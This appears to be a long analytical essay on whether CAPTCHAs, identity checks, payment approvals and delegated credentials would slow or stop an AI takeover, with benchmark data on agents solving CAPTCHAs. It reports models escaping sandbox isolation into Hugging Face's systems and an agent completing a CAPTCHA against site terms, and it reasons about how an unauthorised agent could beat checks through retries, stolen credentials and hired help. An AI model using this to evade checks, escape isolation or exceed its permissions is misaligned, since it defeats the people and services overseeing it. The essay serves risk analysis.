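# Agent payments, agent identity and the argument that real-world friction would stop an AI takeover

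## The argument from friction and the human checks it relies on

The argument from friction is the claim that real-world checks, delays and dependence on people would stop or greatly slow an AI system trying to take power. An AI takeover here means that an AI system gains control over people and resources, and people cannot take that control back. Writers who worry about takeover mostly reason from what a very capable system could work out. Sceptics reply that working out a plan is the easy part, because carrying it out requires money, and a bank will check the identity of whoever opens an account.

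Much of the friction online comes from human checks, which are steps in a process that assume or require a person. Examples include CAPTCHAs (automated tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software), login codes sent to a phone, and the button in a banking app that approves a payment. Engineers built most of these checks to stop fraud and bulk spam, long before anyone had to think about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as browsing, logging in or buying. Companies and standards bodies are now building ways for agents to get through the same processes without a person at each step. Their reason is commercial, since an assistant that stops at every login is less useful. How much this work also weakens a barrier to AI takeover depends on how much the checks would have hindered one.

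### The argument in premises

Sceptics usually make the argument in passing. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. To take power, an AI system would need money, accounts on online services, computing power and help from people.
2. Each of these lies behind checks that assume or demand a person.
3. An AI system acting without permission would fail at some of these checks, or someone would notice it trying.
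4. The checks will still be there, and will still work, when AI systems are capable enough to make the attempt.

So the attempt fails, or it goes slowly enough for people to respond.

The claim that friction would stop an AI takeover attempt is much stronger than the claim that friction would slow it. Friction stops an attempt only if there is at least one check that the system cannot pass, cannot keep retrying and cannot bypass. The weaker claim is enough for a sceptic who just wants to show that people would have time to react, but delay helps only if somebody is watching and has the power to act.

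New agent products bear most directly on the premise that checks persist. A check can stop working because software becomes able to pass it, or because the firm that runs it decides to let software through, which requires no advance in AI.

### What Narayanan, Kapoor and Grace actually claim

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, often come up in discussions of this argument. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute published in April 2025, is mostly about how slowly institutions adopt new technology, though. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and getting people and firms to change how they work, and they see speed limits at every stage. A survey they cite found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took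 nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign whole factories around it. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it, and experiences like that make hospitals careful.

None of that concerns checks that block a single agent. A hospital may take ten years to trust a diagnostic model, but that doesn't affect whether an agent can open an account with a cloud provider today.

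Kapoor and Narayanan make this distinction themselves in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepted their essay's account of slow change in the labour market but not its view of the risks. They explain that these were always two arguments. Slow diffusion is a claim about jobs and the economy, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society prepares. An attacker, they write, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They have human attackers in mind, but the point also applies to an agent acting without permission, since it has no staff to retrain.

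If firms are slow to adopt payment and login systems made for agents, the old checks stay in place longer. Slow adoption can therefore lend some support to the premise that checks persist, but not to the premise that agents fail them.

A later part of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay discusses dangerous AI and comes closer to the argument from friction. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep growing, but hope to keep capability from turning into power by placing defences "downstream" of the model, where harm would happen. For instance, they would rely on mail filters and browser protections to stop phishing more than on a model that refuses to write persuasive email. They point to screening orders for materials as a defence against bioweapons. They think the same defences would help against an AI system that acts against its developer's or user's intent, and that existing controls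 on consequential decisions, "from financial controls to safety regulations", add further protection.

The passage gives the argument from friction only in outline, and "financial controls" is as specific as it gets. It doesn't mention CAPTCHAs or checkout pages, or explain which control would stop which agent. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the core of the thesis as a causal picture of how AI and society affect each other, not a list of particular impacts, so it would be a mistake to read the thesis as a forecast about particular checks.

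They doubt that requiring human approval for every AI action can work as a general method, because it gives up much of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving actions without really reviewing them, or a less safe competitor wins. A payment prompt is this kind of approval, so if they are right, commercial pressure works against some of the checks that the argument from friction needs.

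Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, doubts that intelligence on its own brings power (*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, 2022). She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across an ocean. The difference comes from shared knowledge and from living among people who coordinate. How much someone benefits from these depends on whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them. An AI system would depend on society in the same way, and people might choose to grant it very little. It could lack money, allies, social standing and any evident reason for trust. In one future she sketches, AI systems own nothing, earn nothing and cannot vote, and people treat them with suspicion.

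This is friction too, but it comes from rights and relationships, and Grace makes no claim about CAPTCHAs or payment checks. She calls her points gaps in the case for AI risk that someone may be able to fill. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and she worries that persuasive systems might talk people into handing them power. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, go through her list point by point and contend that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the case for risk avoids them.

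Commercial pressure now works against part of the future that Grace describes. An agent with a login and a spending limit has, in a small way, an account and some money, though both belong to whoever runs it. This puts it between an AI system with nothing and one with a private fortune, but closer to the first.

### A reply: friction works until the adversary gets much better

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The group argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that hospitals and courts are the wrong places to look. In its scenario, the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military.

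This weakens the argument from friction more than the argument about jobs. An agent that starts outside every organisation with nothing does seem to need money, accounts and computing power for a takeover. That need is much less of an obstacle for a system that an AI company already runs on its own servers for its own research. Such a system has computing power from its first day, and no website ever tested whether it was human, because the company went through the checks on its behalf.

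The AI Futures Project concedes that controls on AI systems are valuable in an early period, while the systems are close to human level, and that they give time for something better. It expects ordinary defences to break down later. The group argues that everyday security relies on simplifying assumptions: defenders know for certain who some of their friends are, attackers will spend less than a state would on any one victim, and no attacker will permanently escape the legal order or rewrite it. An adversary far more capable than people violates all of these. The group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is fine against everyone else but useless against Mossad.

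The reply is persuasive about AI systems far more capable than humans, but it depends on AI systems becoming that capable, and it does not show any particular check failing. For agents around human ability, the two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. The argument from friction then depends largely on empirical questions, such as whether an agent can get a bank account.

A second reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (May 2026), grants that institutions are slow to adopt AI but denies that this reveals much about AI itself. It also objects that people have already given AI systems access to consequential decisions, with the US military as the main example, and notes that a computer can hire people. Hiring matters because a takeover would need human help. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against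 their own interest. The reply cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponent, was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time. This is some evidence against the prediction, but winning a debate is not the same as persuading a bank clerk to break a rule. An agent that can pay also may not need to persuade anyone to act against their interest, because it can offer a wage for an innocent-looking task.

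### What a human check proves, and what it does

Human checks differ in what they are supposed to prove. A CAPTCHA is meant to prove presence, which means that some person is there at that moment. Any person will do, so a stranger hired to solve it satisfies it completely. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks to establish identity, or who the customer is. The approval prompt in a banking app is meant to confirm consent, which means that the account holder wants to pay this amount to this shop.

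Proving that a person exists, is present or consents does not prove the other two. A photograph of a passport suggests that a certain woman exists and that someone has a picture of her passport. It does not show that she is at the keyboard or that she agrees to anything. A password proves less than people tend to assume, since it shows only that whoever entered it knows it or has software that stores it, and most people already let a browser fill theirs in.

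Besides proving something, a check can block the visitor, add cost or leave a trace. Most people think of blocking. A charge of ten cents per account is negligible for an agent that needs one account but comes to $100,000 for an operator who wants a million, so a small charge can hold back spam without stopping a single patient intruder. A trace, such as a phone number, a card, a name on a contract or an address in a server log, doesn't keep the intruder out, but if someone looks, they can use it to find the intruder later and freeze what it has gained.

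As technology changes, a check can lose one of these effects and keep others. A CAPTCHA that software can solve no longer blocks software, but solving it still takes a little computing time. A forged document may get an agent past a bank's identity check, but the bank still has an account number, a list of payments and the ability to close the account.

### Principals, and agents with and without permission

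Most agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, that is accountable for them. An agent is authorised if it acts within the permission its principal has given, and unauthorised if it exceeds that permission or has no principal.

The argument from friction is about unauthorised agents, but almost all of the commercial work is about authorised ones. People often confuse the two, for example when they see an assistant book a flight and conclude that the barriers to takeover have gone. The assistant had its owner's card and permission, which a rogue system would have to obtain or do without.

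An unauthorised agent with no principal has no credentials, so it has to steal them, forge them or find a person who will let it use their name. An agent that exceeds its principal's permission may already hold valid credentials. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal security test got around their isolation from the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their principal had not permitted this. Checking credentials does little to stop an agent that already holds valid ones. In that case, it helps to limit what the credentials allow and to have someone who can revoke them.

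By these definitions, an agent that a criminal sends to commit fraud is authorised, because it does what its principal wants, even though the fraud is illegal. This is misuse rather than takeover, and the traces lead to a person whom the police can arrest. The same checks may still have to deal with both.

### Six checks: an illustration with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented. They show how checks combine and estimate nothing about real ones.

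Suppose an agent has to pass six checks, has a 50% chance of passing each, and passing one doesn't change its chance of passing the others. Its chance of passing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The argument from friction is attractive because checks that are weak individually can together stop the agent about 98% of the time.

Suppose the chance of passing four of the six checks rises to 95%, because software has learned to pass them or firms have opened them to agents, while the other two stay at 50%. The chance of passing all six becomes 0.95⁴ × 0.5², or about 20%, which is thirteen times what it was before.

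But if the agent passes one of those two checks only 1% of the time, its chance of passing all six cannot exceed 1%, even if it is certain to pass the other five. If it passes four of those five 95% of the time and the fifth 50% of the time, its overall chance is about 0.4%. The number of checks an agent can usually pass is therefore a poor guide to its overall chance, which depends more on how good the best remaining check is and whether the agent really has to pass it.

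The last condition is easy to forget. If an agent has a 1% chance of passing the hard check but can also try a second route that avoids it and works 30% of the time, it gets past that point about 31% of the time, almost entirely because of the second route.

The assumption that the checks are independent is also doubtful. A stolen identity that opens a bank account may also get a phone contract and an account with a cloud provider. In the extreme case, where any agent that passes one check passes them all, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each of six checks has a 50% chance of passing all six. Dependence can also work against the agent, for instance when a bank that spots a forged document warns other banks. However the checks depend on each other, the chance of passing all of them is never higher than the chance of passing the hardest one.

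Retries greatly raise the chance of success. With three independent tries at each of the six original checks, the chance of passing a given check rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of passing all six rises from 1.6% to about 45%. At the hard check, where each try has a 1% chance of success, 69 tries give slightly better than even odds of passing. Software is well suited to repeated tries because it can run in many copies and boredom doesn't slow it down.

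But retrying helps less if failures leave a trace that someone might notice. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of being noticed and ending the whole attempt. If p is the chance of passing on one try and d is the chance that a failure ends the attempt, an agent that keeps trying gets through with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d). For the hard check, this is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, however many times the agent is willing to try. If the chance of being noticed falls to 1%, the figure rises to about 50%. A check that keeps a poor record of failures is therefore weak against an agent that can retry all day, even if each try is unlikely to succeed.

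The same vigilance helps much less with easy checks, because an agent fails them less often and so gives people fewer failures to notice. With p at 50% and d at 10%, a persistent agent passes each check 91% of the time and all six about 56% of the time.

### What to ask of each case

Any product or standard that takes an agent past a human check changes one or more of these numbers. Which way it changes them is not obvious in advance, because the replacement may be stricter than the check it replaces. Four questions help to sort the cases:

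- Which human check goes: presence, identity or consent? A site may drop it for every visitor, or only for agents that can show something in its place.
- What replaces it? It could be a signature that names the operator, a spending limit, a record that someone can inspect later, or nothing.
- Who can revoke the replacement, and how fast? A bank can freeze an account, but it needs a reason to look.
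- Does the replacement bind an unauthorised agent? A new entrance for agents with credentials does not help an agent that has none, as long as the old entrance keeps its lock. If the agent has stolen a credential, or holds a valid one and oversteps its permission, everything depends on the limits written into that credential and on whether the shop, the bank or the website enforces them.

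## CAPTCHA tests and how well AI agents now pass them

Websites require CAPTCHAs before actions such as signing up, posting or buying tickets. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's test, a person questions a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. In a CAPTCHA, a computer is the judge, and it accepts anyone who completes the task correctly.

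A CAPTCHA sets a task and treats a correct answer as evidence that the user is a person. This works only while people can do the task and software can't. Once software can do it too, a correct answer is no longer evidence that a person is there, and designers have to find another task.

### From distorted text to behavioural signals

CAPTCHAs date from 2000, according to *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026). Early ones showed warped letters because programs that read printed text did badly on anything but clean print. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2026) describes the years since as an arms race. Neural networks learned to read warped text better than people do. Designers then had visitors click every square of a photograph that contained, for example, a traffic light, but image-recognition software learned to do that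 too. Firms such as Arkose Labs then sold small logic puzzles in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons. These stopped software that could only recognise things, but not models that can reason about pictures and text together.

Other designs rely less on the puzzle and more on how the visitor behaves. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The website loads a script from a CAPTCHA provider, and the script sends the provider a record of the visitor's behaviour. The provider may show a puzzle before it issues a token that encodes a risk score. The website's server checks the token with the provider before it lets the visitor continue. If there is no puzzle, the visitor may not notice the check.

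Neither kind of CAPTCHA can tell an assistant shopping for its owner from an agent that isn't acting for anyone. A working CAPTCHA would block them both, since they are both software.

### Puzzles that agents already solve

Liu and colleagues first tested leading models on familiar puzzle types. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 picked the right animal out of a grid every time. On Bingo, where the visitor swaps two cells to complete a row, they passed 80% to 90% of the time. Some other puzzle types in use are much harder.

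Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared CAPTCHA types more systematically in *COGNITION*, giving seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types and counting how often the first answer was right. The models only had to state an answer, not operate a web page. As a working threshold, the researchers called a type broken if the models' average pass rate exceeded 40%. Eleven types met that threshold, including selecting animals, matching images and tracing a path. The researchers also treated a twelfth type, clicking a geometric shape, as broken, with a pass rate that was around 30% but rising. The other six stayed below 20%.

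To pass a CAPTCHA on a real page, an agent has to find the puzzle, solve it, click or drag in the right place, keep track of what it has already done and submit. *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on all of these steps in June 2026, using ten families of puzzle. In some families, the visitor types a short code, solves an arithmetic problem or picks pictures of a given category. In others, the visitor drags a slider or a jigsaw piece into place, chooses the patch that completes an image, or clicks icons or objects in a photograph in a set order. The last two are small board puzzles, in which the visitor restores a scrambled picture or makes a row of five.

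The researchers ran all ten families on clean pages and again on pages with distracting content, including decoy buttons. They built harder variants for five families. For eight, they also checked the action trace, the record of clicks and drags that led to the answer, and counted a correct answer only if the trace looked like a valid attempt. For example, the trace had to show a continuous drag for a slider and a series of legal moves for a board puzzle.

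| Setting in HLL | Families | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 10 | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Distracting content | 10 | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Hard variants | 5 | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Valid action trace required | 8 | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

Warped text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer works as a barrier, since four of the eight models transcribed it perfectly on clean pages. Beyond warped text, the models differ widely. Qwen-Max, the weakest, averaged 9.4% on the same pages that Claude Opus 4.6 mostly solved.

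The table's rows cover different puzzle families, so comparing them understates some of the drops in score. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 98% on clean versions of the five families that have hard variants, so its score fell 36 points on the harder puzzles rather than 28. On the eight families with a trace check, it averaged 88.0% before the check was added.

### Where agents still fail

The trace check lowered scores more than anything else in HLL. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98% to 10% on sliders, and from 96.5% to zero on restoring a scrambled picture, although it could evidently work out where the pieces belonged. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores fell less, and on the row-of-five board it did as well with the check as without it.

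Song and colleagues conclude that producing a valid process is a separate ability from finding the answer. That seems right, but the 23.8% figure has two limitations. They report no human scores, so we can't tell from HLL how many people would also fail the trace check. And some of the failures may come from the software that turns a model's decisions into mouse movements, which developers can improve without a better model.

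Models also struggle with precision. The six types that stayed hard for them in COGNITION were clicking objects in order, placing a dot at an exact spot, picking the largest area, selecting patches, counting dice and matching rotations. The models' written reasoning showed that they often understood the task but gave a position that was slightly off or a count that was badly off. In one dice puzzle, GPT-5 correctly explained that only the top faces matter, but it got a total of 92 when the answer was 69. In a follow-up test, GPT-5 went from 0% to 50% on rotation matching, which left five types that Wang and colleagues consider persistently hard. Clicking icons in order was also the worst family in HLL half a year later, with an average of 21% across the eight models and 55.5% for the best.

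Designers can exploit this. GPT-5 solved the animal puzzle more than 95% of the time when the task was to select a square. When Wang and colleagues changed the task to clicking on every visible eye of the animal, GPT-5's success rate fell to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the new version, with 23.3%.

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new CAPTCHA families around such weaknesses. In one, the visitor counts circles that are visible only when they move against visual noise. In others, the visitor folds a flat pattern into a cube or clicks red dots before they vanish. The best agent, GPT-5.2, scored 5.9%, and the other five models scored between 0.9% and 3.2%. People scored 98.8% and took about 31 seconds per puzzle.

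The gap is real, but the way the researchers chose the families makes it look wider. They kept a family only if one model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed fewer than 30% of its trial puzzles while people passed more than 90%. Puzzles selected this way will be hard for agents, at least for those similar to Gemini 3 Flash. The human pass rate of 98.8% also comes from people with a background in computer science. When eight people without one tried a puzzle from each family, they passed 85.2%, and the lowest score, 66.7%, came from a participant in their eighties. At that average, a shop using these puzzles would turn away about one customer in seven, and it would probably remove them before any agent could solve them.

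### What several tries do to these numbers

Websites commonly offer another puzzle after a wrong answer. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three tries, that gives:

| Pass rate on one try | Where the figure comes from | Chance within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | GPT-5.2 on the 27 new families | 17% |
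| 23.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 in HLL with the trace check | 56% |
| 40% | the threshold in COGNITION | 78% |
| 60% | an easy type, for comparison | 94% |

Claude Opus 4.6 therefore gets through more often than not, even in the setting where it looked weakest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 45.0%, would get through about 83% of the time.

The acceptable pass rate for a CAPTCHA depends on what it protects. Liu and colleagues regard even 50% as a critical failure and want rates near zero, because one success can be enough to reach sensitive data. That is far stricter than the 40% threshold, under which a CAPTCHA type can count as unbroken even if most agents would pass it within three attempts. Wang and colleagues are mostly concerned with attackers who need thousands of solutions and so care about the price of each one. An agent trying to take power might need only one account at a given service, so the stricter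 standard fits the friction argument better.

Assuming that tries are independent overstates the agents' chances, though, because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the row-of-five board 60% of the time with the trace check but never restored a scrambled picture, so extra tries at that puzzle would not help. If the website picks one of the eight families at random and uses it for all three tries, the model's chance of passing is about 49% instead of 56%, based on HLL's separate scores for each family. In *CaptchaArena* (2026), a dataset with 20 types of interactive puzzle, an agent trained on the dataset passed 70.5% of the time on one try and 86.0% within five, whereas five independent tries would have taken it above 99%.

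Agents might also learn from their failures, which would raise their success rate. Wang and colleagues tested this on nine hard CAPTCHA types by letting GPT-5 remember its earlier attempts in a session. It succeeded within three tries 24.4% of the time, compared with 21.0% from the formula. With only five rounds per type, that difference is too small to support a conclusion.

Rate limits cap n, the number of tries, and their effect depends heavily on the details of the cap. Suppose an agent passes 5.9% of the time and its tries are again independent. If the website locks it out permanently after three failures, it has a 17% chance of getting in. If the website instead allows three tries an hour, the agent gets 72 tries in a day and has an almost 99% chance of passing at least once. The hourly limit holds back a spammer but delays this agent by only about a day.

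A permanent lockout is the better defence against a patient intruder, but the website has to recognise the visitor when it returns, and a CAPTCHA puzzle can't identify returning visitors. Capping the number of attempts doesn't make a weak puzzle secure either, because an agent that passes 60% of the time will probably get through on its first try.

### How long a new design lasts

All three benchmarks tested models whose makers have since released newer ones, and some later results are out. Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group published the most striking of these in September, in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). UI-Venus-2 is a browser agent, which operates websites through the pages and buttons made for people, and it also works on phones and desktop computers. Its larger version has 27 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading general models, but it passed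 54.5% of 319 puzzles from the new families that Liu and colleagues had designed. No agent had previously reached 10% on those families.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because UI-Venus-2's developers tested their own system and used only 15 of the 27 families. But the best general model scored 20.4% on the same test, so most of UI-Venus-2's lead over other systems seems to come from the system itself and not from an easier selection. Most likely, a small specialised system closed much of the gap between people and agents within a year, before the large general ones did.

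The report also shows that a single score is a poor measure of a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 90.0% on clean pages in HLL, got 2.8% on those 319 puzzles and 16.0% on Ant Group's own benchmark. The tests used different puzzles and different software to connect the model to the page. A determined operator will look for a setup that works, so the higher scores are a better guide to what an agent could do on similar puzzles.

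Three general models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) scored between 49.4% and 69.2% on the more familiar CAPTCHA types in CaptchaArena. The agent trained on the dataset passed at least 90% of the tests in eight of the 20 types, and it came within five points of the human reference on seven of those eight.

Designers are still finding CAPTCHAs that people can solve and AI agents mostly fail. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents puzzles made of moving dots. Any single frame looks like noise, but when the clip plays, people see letters, a turning object or a human figure in motion. In a test of 600 such puzzles, each with six possible answers, people scored 99.6%. Ten models driving the same browser agent scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, while random guessing would give 16.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 20.8% with its own computer-use tools. When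 the researchers removed the moving background and left everything else unchanged, GPT-5.4's score in the browser agent rose from 16.8% to 61.7%, so the difficulty is in separating the figure from the background.

Even if agents score no better than chance, a test with six options doesn't protect a website well, because blind guessing succeeds 42% of the time in three tries. Requiring two correct answers in a row would cut the chance of guessing correctly to under 3% per attempt, while people would still pass about 99% of the time. That fix works only as long as agents are guessing, and Zhang and colleagues say that they are measuring a gap in current agents and don't claim that machines will never close it. The same worry lies behind proposals for personhood credentials, which would let people show they are human without completing a task.

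### Test pages and live websites

Song, Liu, Wang and their colleagues all worked with test pages or stored puzzles. A live website also has signals about the visitor's device and network, such as the address a request comes from and whether the browser looks ordinary. An agent that solves the puzzle can still fail the CAPTCHA because of a risk score based on these signals. HLL's trace check imitates a small part of this process, but Song and colleagues say it doesn't reproduce full bot detection.

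Conversely, a visitor with a good score may never see a puzzle, in which case the pass rates above don't apply. Websites that want business from shopping assistants have begun to exempt agents that sign their requests. Agents may therefore get into real websites more or less often than the benchmark scores suggest. The scores do show that, at least for the common types of puzzle, solving one is no longer enough to show that a visitor is human. Websites now have to rely more on device and network signals, about which there is much less public evidence.

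Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that services that hire people to solve CAPTCHAs charge roughly 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle, with 80% to 90% of answers correct on the first try. They put the cost of a model's solution at under ten cents for the broken types, so hired people may well still be cheaper. On the new families, GPT-5.2's run on 135 puzzles cost about $3,122 and produced eight correct answers, or roughly $390 for each.

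A criminal with a bank card could always pay to get past CAPTCHAs, so better models change little for them. Better models matter more for an agent with no money and no principal. Until recently, such an agent needed a person to solve the CAPTCHA and a way to pay them, and the payment might have left a trace. An agent that can solve CAPTCHAs itself doesn't need the person or the payment.

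## Browser agents and delegated credentials

Solving a CAPTCHA can get an agent onto a website, but it does not log the agent in to an account. Most of the things people want agents to do, such as paying a bill or reordering groceries, require access to someone's account. An agent can get this access in two main ways. A browser agent can work in a session where the person has already logged in, so the website treats the agent's actions as the person's. Alternatively, the service can issue a delegated credential, a token or key that gives the agent limited, revocable use of the account.

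With either method, a person usually still passes the login check, and the agent acts after that. The methods differ in how much information the service has about who is acting, and in what anyone can do when the agent misbehaves.

### Working inside someone else's session

After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a cookie, a long random string that the browser sends back with each request. While the cookie is valid, the site treats whoever sends it as the account holder. A browser agent in the same browser therefore needs no password and can do almost anything the account holder can. The exceptions are steps that require fresh proof of identity, such as adding a new payee at a bank that sends a code to confirm the change.

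The session can run on the user's own computer. In OpenAI's desktop app, ChatGPT requests access to each new website unless the user has chosen a more permissive setting. It may suggest Chrome when an extension there can use a session where the user is already signed in.

The agent's browser can also run on a remote machine. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent pauses at a login page and asks the user to take over its virtual browser. According to OpenAI, the system captures no screenshots while the user types, which helps keep the password from the model. Cookies persist between sessions, as in an ordinary browser, until the user clears them.

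OpenAI's newer cloud browser was more restricted at launch. OpenAI told website owners that it could not sign in to websites or complete payments. OpenAI later allowed sign-ins. According to Notebookcheck, the agent now stops at the login page, and a separate model checks where the data would go and whether the page looks like phishing before a form appears. The user types the password and any two-factor code into the form, which sends them straight to the remote browser.

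Careful handling of the password doesn't limit what the agent can do after the user signs in, because the agent then needs only the cookie. The cookie doesn't record which task the user had in mind. If someone signs in on Monday to compare electricity plans, the agent may still be able to change the plan on Thursday.

An agent can also misuse a session without having a goal of its own. In prompt injection, someone hides text on a web page and the model mistakes it for an instruction. OpenAI names prompt injection and data leaks as risks of its site tools, which are functions that a website offers to ChatGPT for use in the signed-in session.

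### OAuth, step by step

OAuth is the usual standard for delegated credentials. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published version 2.0 in 2012. Suppose that an agent wants to read someone's bank transactions and that the bank supports OAuth. The most common form works like this:

1. **Request.** The agent's software sends the user's browser to the bank's own website. The request identifies the app and lists the permissions it wants, called scopes. One scope might cover reading transactions and another making payments.
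2. **Consent.** The user logs in at the bank, which then shows a screen with the app's name and the scopes. The user accepts or refuses. The app never handles the password.
3. **Token.** If the user accepts, the bank sends the browser back to the app with a single-use code, and the app exchanges the code for an access token. In current practice, the app must also present a secret that matches its original request, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
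4. **Use.** The app attaches the token to every request. The bank checks that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired and that its scopes cover the action.
5. **Expiry.** Access tokens often last for minutes or hours. Many services also issue a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.
6. **Revocation.** The user or the bank cancels the permission. The refresh token then stops working, but some services check access tokens only for a valid signature and an expiry time. An access token that such a service has already issued keeps working until it expires. If tokens last an hour and the cancellation comes at a random moment, that leaves half an hour on average.

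If an agent tries to make a payment with a token that has only a read scope, the bank's server rejects the request, whatever reasoning led the model to make it.

The user takes part only in the login and the consent screen. A refresh token can last for months, so one consent can cover thousands of later actions. This mattered less in 2012, when a developer had programmed in advance what an app would do with its permissions. A calendar app with permission to delete events typically deletes one when the user presses a button, whereas an agent with the same permission chooses which events to delete.

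| | Shared session | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the service sees | The account holder | The account holder and the app acting for them |
| What the agent can do | Nearly everything the account holder can | What the scopes allow |
| How to end the access | Log out, clear the cookies or change the password | Cancel the app's permission; the person stays logged in |
| What the service has to build | Nothing | An interface for apps, with scopes and a consent screen |

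As the last row shows, browser agents work on websites that have made no preparations for them, which probably explains much of their appeal. In *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, said that he and other industry leaders had expected technical protocols to drive agent shopping. A year later, he credited its growth to mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

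### Where Dots and Muse hand back to the user

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026, less than a month after Meta released Muse, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Both are personal agents that keep working on tasks such as email and travel. Each dot has its own browser on a computer in the cloud. OpenAI has retired Atlas, its separate AI browser, according to the index of help pages in OpenAI's *ChatGPT*.

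Dots can work through more than 10,000 plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, and can operate websites that have no plugin. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may choose a connected app over the browser when the app can complete the task directly. Users don't have to pick, so they may not think about which kind of access they are giving.

**Logins.** A dot can fill in a login that the user has saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager, if the user approves, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports OpenAI's statement that the underlying model doesn't see the password. The user only has to approve the login instead of typing the password into a form.

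Agents often stop at CAPTCHAs too, though the reason has changed. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for running agents at the Chinese firm Alibaba Cloud, distinguishes planned handovers, such as at a login where the agent has no password, from unplanned ones, such as at a CAPTCHA it fails. By 2026, models could solve many common CAPTCHAs, so a handover may now be a choice. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the tester had to step in at a CAPTCHA, and some other sites refused the login altogether. But in Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You*, ChatGPT paused at a CAPTCHA, asked whether to continue, and then completed it without trouble. The writer added that this probably breaks most websites' terms of service. These are single tests on different sites, but the second shows that the pause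 can come from the product's rules, which an unauthorised agent has no reason to follow, rather than an inability to solve the puzzle.

Both products require more from the user for purchases. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced on November 13, 2026, the dot can fill a basket, but the user must approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) compares this to the way Muse works. The shop receives a substitute for the card number, and neither the shop nor the dot gets the real one. Many web shops don't require such a check from a human customer with a saved card.

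Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* says that a dot can also make approved purchases with payment methods already saved on a shop's website. OpenAI still requires approval, but a shop that doesn't ask for new verification will accept an order from anyone using the session. The approval then depends on OpenAI's software and on the dot recognising that it is making a purchase. The article advises users to tell their dot that a budget is a limit on spending, not permission to spend.

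OpenAI also restricts what a dot can do when it looks for ways to help in the background. It can only read from connected apps and can't send messages or control the browser. Users can write custom rules about which actions need approval, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a dot acts. In its later update, however, OpenAI counts it as an improvement that dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. This is reasonable for customers to want, but it means that earlier consent covers more actions and the model has to judge how far that consent extends.

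### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can log in to a user's shopping accounts and place orders. Amazon didn't want the agent shopping on its site. The dispute is about who counts as the website's user when an agent acts in a customer's account, a question that arises wherever agents share their users' sessions.

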